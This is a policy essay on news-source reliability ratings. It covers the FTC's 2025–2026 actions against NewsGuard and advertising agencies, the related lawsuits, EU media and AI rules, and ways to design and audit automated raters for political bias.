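
Public funding is still a fair reason for suspicion even when it is legal. A rater that depends on one administration's contracts has a reason not to offend it. NewsGuard also launched an auditing service in 2023 to help AI companies meet commitments they had made to the Biden White House, and such a business needs good relations with the government in power. If the complaint against the State Department is that officials should not influence which news organisations Americans trust, it applies equally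 to officials who want the opposite result.

### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that GDI and NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. That month Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, told Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple that NewsGuard belonged to a "censorship cartel". President Trump made both men chairmen of their agencies in January 2025.

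On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It had 31 parts and covered the period since 2018, when the company began. The FTC asked for the ratings and the methods behind them, NewsGuard's finances, its customers' names and its communications with them. GDI received a similar demand.

The FTC's legal theory is worth considering. An advertiser is free to avoid any site it likes, but competing advertising agencies that agree to avoid the same sites may break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. A site they avoid can't win back business by offering one agency a lower price, and readers may lose an outlet that some advertisers would have supported. A third party's exclusion list would give agencies a convenient way to coordinate. Ferguson writes in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that 17 such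 demands were still outstanding in March 2026, and that the recipients included agencies, trade associations, rating organisations and advocacy groups.

NewsGuard replied that it was far too small to matter in such a case, with less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. This weakens the claim that NewsGuard was depriving conservative media of income, but it does not fully answer the FTC, which can collect evidence from a small company about an agreement among large ones.

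### The advertising orders

On 23 June 2025 the FTC announced that it would approve a merger between Omnicom and Interpublic, the world's third and fourth largest buyers of advertising space for clients. The main condition was that the new company must not direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. The agency's competition director said in a statement that individual advertisers would remain free to choose where their advertisements appeared.

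That version did not rule out using NewsGuard, which says its criteria are not political. Newsmax, GB News and a group that included the Conservative Political Action Conference then told the FTC that the wording might not achieve its purpose. In September 2025 the FTC added a definition of "political or ideological viewpoints" that included opinions about "the veracity of news reporting" and about whether a publisher follows journalistic standards.

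This definition covers almost everything a source rater does. Correcting errors is a journalistic standard, and whether an outlet publishes falsehoods is a question of veracity. Under the order, an agency that prefers sites that correct their errors is acting on ideology. Ferguson argues that the order doesn't name NewsGuard and applies to any rater.

The FTC acted before any new boycott because, it reasoned, a larger company would find collusion easier. That could justify banning competing agencies from agreeing on which outlets to avoid, but it is harder to see why it justifies restricting how a single agency uses information about accuracy. TechFreedom, a think tank, told the FTC that the first version already raised "grave First Amendment problems", according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs Blast Omnicom-IPG Merger Conditions*.

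In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more large agency groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, in a federal court in Texas and settled with them almost immediately. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reports that the agencies neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. Because they settled, no trial tested the evidence of a boycott. The FTC later announced a similar proposed order for a fifth group, Havas. A separate American case that accused advertisers of an illegal boycott through a trade body was dismissed in March 2026.

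Advertisers can still ask their agencies for NewsGuard's ratings, but many leave such choices to the agency, and those that don't ask will now advertise without the ratings. NewsGuard cites an industry study in which an average automated campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than an advertiser can inspect. Crovitz told The Washington Times (2026) that the FTC was itself pushing agencies into a group boycott of ratings like his.

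### Two watchdogs in court

Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, was the first to challenge the inquiry successfully. In November 2023, it reported that X was showing large companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts, and several companies stopped advertising there. It received its own FTC demand in May 2025 and sued the agency in June.

On 15 August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before full trial. She found that the FTC probably would not have issued the demand if it had not wanted to retaliate for the article. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025), a very critical commentary, reproduces some of her evidence. Before Trump chose him as chairman, Ferguson had said on a podcast that the FTC should take investigative steps because "progressives"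 fighting disinformation would not give up after the election. He later hired several senior staff who had publicly commented on Media Matters.

In October 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending the injunction. The majority noted that the FTC had not stated in its demand which law Media Matters might have broken, but left the agency free to prove later that it had a legitimate reason. The dissenting judge saw Ferguson's remarks as a campaign against censorship. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group with no obvious sympathy for Media Matters, said courts almost never block such a demand before the agency has tried to enforce it.

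NewsGuard at first cooperated, handing over more than 41,000 pages and meeting with FTC staff at least ten times. On 15 January 2026 the staff dropped their request for financial records and the names of individual subscribers, but they still wanted to know which businesses used the ratings. The next day NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel the demand, and on 6 February 2026 it sued. The suit also challenged the Omnicom order.

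The company's evidence of harm included legal costs approaching 30% of its income from services for advertisers. It also feared that officials would pressure any customers it named. Its complaint quotes Ferguson as saying in an April 2025 interview that regulators can "cost you a lot of money" and that the easiest course is to obey them. Because the complaint gives only fragments of the interview, these quotes are weaker evidence of his plans than his posts naming NewsGuard.

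In March 2026 the FTC rejected NewsGuard's request. Ferguson wrote the order himself, although the request accused him of bias. He argued that every such demand costs money, that NewsGuard had not changed what it published in nine months, and that only a court could force it to comply. He also cited the other recipients as proof that nobody had singled NewsGuard out.

The last point deserves some weight, but less than Ferguson gave it. An investigation of 17 organisations can still target a viewpoint they share, and Sooknanan had found retaliation in the same investigation. NewsGuard's persistence also does not show that the demand did no harm, because customers may leave quietly and a smaller rater might have given up.

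On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demands to NewsGuard, GDI and Media Matters, saying that the settlements with the agencies had resolved the issue. GDI had sued in November 2025. Media Matters ended its case in May after the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand.

NewsGuard was in a worse position because the orders that kept agencies from using its ratings were still in force. Judge Dabney Friedrich nevertheless refused a preliminary injunction. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, a lawyer for NewsGuard said the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right. Friedrich did not rule that the FTC had acted lawfully, and NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again.

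NewsGuard appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 6 October 2026. NewsGuard's lawyer asked for an injunction against the merger condition and argued that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private parties, as MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports. The judges asked him what harm the FTC's actions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

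Under *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, officials may criticise speech and try to persuade people, but they may not use their powers to coerce private companies into suppressing it. *A First Amendment Win*, from the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, argues that the demand to NewsGuard clearly met the test for unlawful coercion. The advertising orders look like an even clearer case, since they directly bar companies from using certain kinds of information. The FTC defends the orders as a way to prevent collusion, and the D.C. Circuit may decide the appeal on the question of harm without resolving that dispute.

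The constitutional question would be much the same even if NewsGuard's ratings were badly biased. Conservatives who distrust NewsGuard have a practical reason to care about the outcome, because a later administration could use the same powers against a conservative rater.

### Visa bans and state lists

In December 2025 the State Department also barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans' views. The five included Clare Melford, the head of the Global Disinformation Index, and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the EU's rules for online platforms. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and misinformation.

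Breton had held public power over American companies, so the dispute with him was at least partly between governments. Melford ran a private organisation that published ratings and sold them to advertisers. Barring her from the United States penalises her for that work, though no court has found it unlawful. Researchers who need to travel there may well conclude that similar work could get them barred too.

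In China, the state does the rating. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, publishes a list of outlets whose news other websites may republish. The October 2021 edition had 1,358 entries, including state media and government bodies, but omitted Caixin, a financial news group known for its investigative reporting. Caixin could still publish, but other sites could no longer legally carry its stories, which cut it off from many readers.

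China's list of approved sources resembles a rating system with only two scores, and the government can leave a source off without publicly finding that any of its stories were false. The FTC has done nothing close to this, since American advertising agencies may still follow a client's request and NewsGuard still publishes. But China's list shows how easily a government could use a technical category such as "approved source" to control the press.

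### One threshold for thousands of outlets

Automation makes biased ratings more dangerous because it applies the same error everywhere. Suppose 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning outlets are equally good, with true scores on each side spread evenly from 40 to 80. A platform that excludes everything below 60 removes 500 outlets on each side. If the scoring program marks right-leaning outlets four points too low, the platform also excludes the 100 right-leaning outlets with true scores from 60 to 64, but no additional left-leaning ones.

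Someone who looked at only one of those 100 outlets would find little wrong, because four points is well within the normal range of disagreement between raters. Human editors and advertising buyers also have prejudices, but not all the same ones, so an outlet that one of them rejects can try another. The outlet loses that option if every platform and chatbot uses the same program.

The choice of threshold can do as much harm as the scores. A platform that quietly raised it from 60 to 65 would exclude 125 more outlets on each side in the unbiased version of this example. If one party's outlets clustered between 60 and 65, a company could choose the higher threshold for political reasons and describe it as a quality improvement. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and invites publishers to reply, but they can't contest a platform's threshold if the platform doesn't disclose it. Contesting it would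 be even harder once a developer had used the ratings to train a model, because the model's answers would reflect the ratings without showing any score.

Automation also makes it easier for a government to put pressure on news outlets, because fewer companies make the decisions that affect them. Officials once had to influence thousands of separate decisions to change which outlets thousands of advertisers support. The FTC has sought to do it through orders covering five agency groups. A handful of companies run the leading chatbots, so a government that wanted certain outlets to disappear from their answers would again need to pressure only a few companies, and the pressure might never become public.

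A government could also bias the ratings by choosing the reference labels, without changing the scoring program. If officials labelled a few hundred friendly outlets reliable and a few hundred critical ones unreliable, a program that learned from those labels would extend the same bias to thousands of other outlets, and officials could truthfully say that no civil servant had rated them. The program could still appear highly accurate, because researchers would test it against the same labels.

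Automated raters are easier to test for political bias than human raters. A researcher can give a program the same article under a liberal and a conservative masthead, thousands of times if necessary, and measure how the score changes. This is impossible with an analyst who remembers the first reading. But outsiders can run such a test only if the owner lets them use the program, and the owner of a biased program has good reason to refuse.

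## Rules and designs that limit political misuse

Raters, platforms and lawmakers can make it harder to use source scores against political opponents. Each safeguard blocks only some kinds of misuse.

### Published criteria, reasons and appeals

An outlet can dispute a score only if it knows which rule it broke and what the evidence was. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and explains how it judged an outlet on each one. The Washington Free Beacon used such an explanation to get a false accusation removed, but its score stayed the same. NewsGuard decided that complaint itself, and an independent appeals panel would be fairer.

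NewsGuard states that AI plays no role in its judgements, so a person can always answer for them. An automated rater would have to record which article and which evidence led to each deduction. Srba and colleagues point out that a program can detect separate signals while a person decides what they mean. However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its score, so an appeal should include rerunning the program with the disputed evidence corrected.

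Published rules also help people who want to cheat. A site owner who knows what share of factual articles earns a top rating can add just enough reworded news agency reports to reach it. A rater can make this harder by keeping secret which articles it will sample and by relying on evidence that takes years to build, such as a record of corrections. Keeping the criteria secret would be worse than publishing them, because an honest outlet could not tell whether a low rating was a mistake or a political attack.

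### Several raters instead of one

Suppose each of three raters wrongly rejects 10% of honest outlets, and a platform excludes an outlet only when at least two of them reject it. If their mistakes are independent, the platform wrongly excludes 2.8% of honest outlets:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The figure is about 5.8% if all three wrongly reject the same 5% of outlets, perhaps because they rely on the same fact-checkers, and make their other mistakes independently. Adding a rater that copies another does not reduce wrongful rejections.

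If several raters are used, a government also has to influence at least two of them to get a newspaper excluded. Using several raters does not protect against a government that restricts the use of ratings in general, as the FTC's orders to advertising agencies do.

### Politically balanced panels of ordinary people

A platform can also ask the public, as Pennycook and Rand did in their 2019 surveys about 60 news sources. People rated their trust from 1 to 5, and the researchers gave each party equal weight so that the larger one could not outvote the smaller:

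panel score = (Democrats' average + Republicans' average) / 2

MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* reports the party averages below, which come from one of the surveys. The last column is calculated using the formula.

| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Panel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
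| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The balanced ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. This high correlation comes largely from both the panel and the fact-checkers giving very low marks to hyperpartisan and fake sites. They disagreed much more about mainstream outlets, according to Nieman Lab. The panel also gave hyperpartisan and fake sites the same score, so it might treat an accurate but strongly opinionated site like one that invents stories.

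People might rate news sites tactically if they knew their ratings mattered. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, tested this with 984 Americans and 89 sites. They told half the participants that Facebook would receive the overall results, with the goal of showing trusted sites to more users. The correlation between participants' ratings and fact-checkers' ratings was 0.88 in this group and 0.87 in the other. The parties' ratings moved slightly further apart, but the shifts were about equal and cancelled out.

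No politician was urging these participants to rate outlets in a particular way. If Republicans gave every mainstream outlet the lowest mark, the panel score in the table would fall from 2.6 to 1.95, barely above the score for fake news sites. A platform can stop organised groups from flooding the survey by inviting a random sample of users, but those users could still follow a party leader's advice.

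The main weakness is that people distrust news sources they don't know. Participants in the 2020 study recognised only about 30% of the sources and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest, so Epstein and colleagues warn that platforms would rank reputable but little-known outlets unfairly low. A newsroom that has just opened in a county without a newspaper would probably score about as badly as a fake news site.

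In 2018, Facebook planned to ignore ratings from people who did not recognise a source. Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018) reports that this greatly reduces the difference in ratings between mainstream and fake sites. Rand told MIT News that the people who know a fake news site are mostly those who like it.

Epstein and colleagues suggest showing people sample articles before they rate a site, or having them rate articles without knowing the source and averaging the ratings for each site. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, each participant rated 20 of 207 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* cites this and similar research and says that even fairly small groups of non-experts can be about as accurate as experts.

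Paying survey participants to rate news sites could be cheap. If each participant rated 20 articles, it would take 170,000 participants to get ten ratings for each of 20 articles from each of 17,000 sites. Epstein and colleagues paid $1 per participant for a ten-minute survey. At that rate the total would be about $170,000, though prices may have risen since. But it is hard to tell from a headline and a few lines whether a plausible story is true, and language models are good at writing plausible stories.

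It is also unclear whether balanced panels would work elsewhere. Rand said the results might not apply in countries with weaker traditions of press freedom. In a country with six parties, somebody would have to decide which camps to balance, and a government might want to make that decision.

### Agreement across political camps

Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections to posts, does not need to know anyone's party. Users rate one another's notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful. In simplified form, the program fits this model to the ratings:

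rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's slant)

The program estimates all of these terms from the ratings. The last term accounts for support that comes from only one camp, so a note needs a high quality term to be shown.

The same method could rate news outlets. Suppose 80 left-wing users, at position −1, and 20 right-wing users, at position +1, rate two newspapers. The first gets 5 from everyone on the left and 2 from everyone on the right, and the second gets 4 from everyone. The plain averages are 4.4 and 4.0, so the first newspaper ranks higher. The model instead splits the first newspaper's ratings into a shared part of 3.5 and a slant of −1.5, which gives 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 on the left and 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 on the right. The second newspaper's shared part is 4, so it ranks higher when only the shared parts are compared.

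A panel with equal weights for the two sides would also give the first newspaper 3.5, but the model finds the camps itself, which would help in a country with many parties. A stricter rule would give each outlet the lower of the two camps' averages. Under that rule, mainstream outlets in Pennycook and Rand's survey would score 2.3, Fox News 2.4, hyperpartisan sites 1.8 and fake sites 1.7. This would preserve the most important distinction, which is between the first two groups and the last two.

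But requiring agreement gives each camp something close to a veto. A politician whom a newspaper has accurately accused of corruption could tell supporters to rate it badly, and its score would fall because its reporting was effective. The highest scores would go to outlets that offend nobody. Outlets are also harder to judge than notes, because users can check a note's claim by following its link but would rate an outlet mostly on its reputation.

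*References to unbiased sources* found that users rate community fact-checks as more helpful when the fact-checks cite unbiased sources. A platform could therefore rate outlets indirectly, and perhaps more safely, by counting how often they are cited as evidence in notes that both camps accept. It would have to ignore rejected notes, because links to the Pravda network have already appeared in Community Notes, and it would learn little about small outlets that notes seldom cite.

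Readers seem to accept such corrections. In *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with 102 participants, Phan Vu and Saling (2026) found that both Community Notes and expert fact-checks reduced confidence in false posts. The sample was too small to establish that the two work equally well, and the experiment did not test ratings of outlets.

### Certifying how an outlet works

The Journalism Trust Initiative, led by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, certifies an outlet's procedures and does not judge its stories. It uses a standard published in 2019 through CEN, the European standards body. An outlet publishes answers to questions about matters such as its ownership, income, editorial rules and corrections. An outside auditor can then check whether the outlet does what it says and issue a certificate.

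This avoids the most contested part of source rating. NewsGuard's critics object mainly to its judgements about false content, such as its treatment of Newsmax's interview about a shooting. An auditor who checks whether an outlet corrects its errors and names its owner has much less room for political preference. The outside audit also addresses a weakness in the Global Disinformation Index's method, which relied on published policies without checking whether outlets followed them.

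Certifying an outlet's procedures doesn't guarantee that its stories are true. A state broadcaster can document its procedures well and still repeat its government's falsehoods. An exiled newsroom may go uncertified because naming its reporters or funders would endanger them, and a small local paper may not have time for an audit. There seems to be no published test of whether certified outlets make fewer errors than similar uncertified ones. A platform can reasonably count a certificate in an outlet's favour, but because certification is voluntary, the lack of one is very weak evidence that an outlet is unreliable.

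### Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since 8 August 2025, protects media in the European Union from arbitrary decisions by large platforms. An outlet declares to the platform that it is editorially independent of governments, parties and foreign states, and that it answers to a media regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body such as a press council. It also declares that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

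If the platform accepts the declaration, it must give the outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis, before suspending the outlet's content or reducing its visibility for breaking the platform's terms. If the platform rejects the declaration, the outlet can go to mediation or out-of-court dispute settlement. Platforms must also publish yearly figures on the restrictions they impose and the declarations they reject.

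These rules give outlets a chance to object before they lose readers, but the platform still decides. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, stresses in *European Media Freedom Act* that Article 18 does not prevent platforms from removing content. The safeguards also don't apply when platforms act against illegal content or fulfil certain duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2024) adds that platforms' commitments under the EU's code on disinformation would continue.

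Article 18 leaves a further gap for source rating. It covers restrictions that a platform justifies by its terms and conditions, so a platform that ranks every outlet by a reliability score might argue that it has not restricted anyone on those grounds, even if a low score makes an outlet almost invisible. The rule also doesn't cover advertisers who use exclusion lists.

Outlets declare their own compliance, so some declarations may be false. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality for media service providers* (2026) ask platforms to publish the declarations and encourage them to let fact-checkers report suspicious ones. A platform that receives a report should check with the regulator or self-regulatory body. The Commission also writes that platforms should not reject a declaration because they dislike the outlet's content.

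This limits the power of platforms and fact-checkers but gives regulators and press councils more influence. Liberties, a civil liberties group, told the Commission that in many southern and eastern EU countries self-regulatory bodies do not exist, do not function or lack independence. A government that controls the regulator could help friendly outlets prove their status and obstruct critical ones. Liberties wanted platforms to assess how editorial oversight works in practice rather than whether a formal body exists.

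### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 but kept the August date for these transparency duties, with a narrow exception for older generative systems. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms the August date.

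Under guidelines that the Commission approved in July 2026, public interest includes politics, public health, justice and scientific developments open to public debate, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* reports that the exception applies only if reviewers examine the substance of a text, including its facts. A superficial or automated check is not enough, and readers must be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility. The publisher also loses the exception if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text.

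Both laws therefore treat machine-written news that a person has properly reviewed much like any other news. The AI Act does not require a label for it, and the Commission's guidelines on the Media Freedom Act confirm that Article 18 protects it. The laws differ in less clear cases.

| Machine-written article | Label under the AI Act | Declaration under the Media Freedom Act |
|---|---|---|
| An editor checks the facts, and the publisher is named and responsible | Not required | Possible |
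| An editor only glances at it | Required | Unclear |
| AI substantially rewrites it after approval | Required | Unclear |
| Nobody reviews it | Required | Not truthfully possible |

Some cases are unclear because neither Article 18 nor its guidelines define how thorough a review must be. In the last case, a content farm could comply with the AI Act by labelling all its articles but could not truthfully make the declaration.

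Neither law requires anyone to decide whether a story is true, so both are less useful for censorship than a law against false news would be. They are also less useful against false news, because an editor can review an invented story and approve it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a review took place, and since readers trust labelled articles less, publishers have a reason to exaggerate how much they check. An authority could also investigate reviews at critical newspapers more thoroughly than at friendly ones. Raters can still use the rules, because a publisher that claims the exception has to name somebody responsible, and a rater can check whether that person exists.

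### A bias audit for automated scores

Anyone who can submit articles to an automated rater can test it for political bias. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

The auditor starts by scoring 200 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning outlets twice, once with their names shown and once with them hidden. The left-leaning outlets average 72 points with names and 70 without, while the right-leaning outlets average 60 with names and 66 without. Showing the names therefore raises the average left-leaning score by 2 points and lowers the average right-leaning score by 6.

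That is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because some of the right-leaning outlets may deserve their bad reputation. The auditor should also ask the program to guess each outlet from the text alone, as Eldifrawi and colleagues did, and leave out any outlets it recognises.

Next, the auditor writes 1,000 pairs of articles that differ only in their partisan cues. In one version, a Democratic mayor takes a bribe and a conservative group criticises her. In the other, the mayor is a Republican and the critics are liberal. The auditor must invent the people and places and switch off the program's web search, because changing a real mayor's party would make the article false, and flagging it would be correct.

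Suppose the program flags both versions as unreliable in 50 pairs of articles, only the version with conservative cues in 60, and only the version with liberal cues in 20. An unbiased program would split the 80 one-sided flags about evenly. A split of 60 to 20 would almost never happen by chance, and differences in quality can't explain it because the two versions in each pair are otherwise identical.

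The auditor then measures the effect on real outlets. People with different politics fact-check a random sample of each outlet's stories without seeing the outlet's name. The auditor compares only outlets with similar error rates. All 800 outlets in this table are reliable, so every flag is a mistake.

| Stories without serious errors | Left-leaning outlets wrongly flagged | Right-leaning outlets wrongly flagged |
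|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 6 of 300 (2%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| 90% to 95% | 10 of 100 (10%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| All | 16 of 400 (4%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The overall gap is 6 percentage points, but among outlets of equal quality it is 2. Most of the gap exists because more of the right-leaning outlets in this example are in the lower quality group. A critic could exaggerate the bias by publishing only the bottom row, or a company could hide it by attributing the whole gap to quality.

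With only 800 outlets, a gap of 2 points could easily be chance, and the auditor would need about six times as many to detect it reliably. Fact-checking is the expensive part of the audit, since 20 stories from each outlet already means 16,000 checks. The paired articles cost little and can reveal a small bias much sooner, but they don't show how many real outlets the bias harms.

The auditor should run the same comparison on unreliable outlets, since a program can also favour one side by failing to flag that side's unreliable outlets. The auditor should also count refusals, because a program that refused more often for one side could leave that side's outlets unrated. When Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 120B to rate outlets, it initially gave no valid rating in nearly 9% of cases. They also asked each question in two wordings and two languages, ten times each, a sensible precaution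 against results that depend on a single prompt.

Finally, the auditor publishes the results for both sides, along with the instructions, the version of the program and the threshold for a flag. The auditor should keep some of the paired articles secret, so that the company can't train its program to pass the test, and has to repeat the audit whenever the program changes. If the company refuses to let outsiders test its program, an advertiser or chatbot developer that pays for the scores can require access for auditors in the contract.
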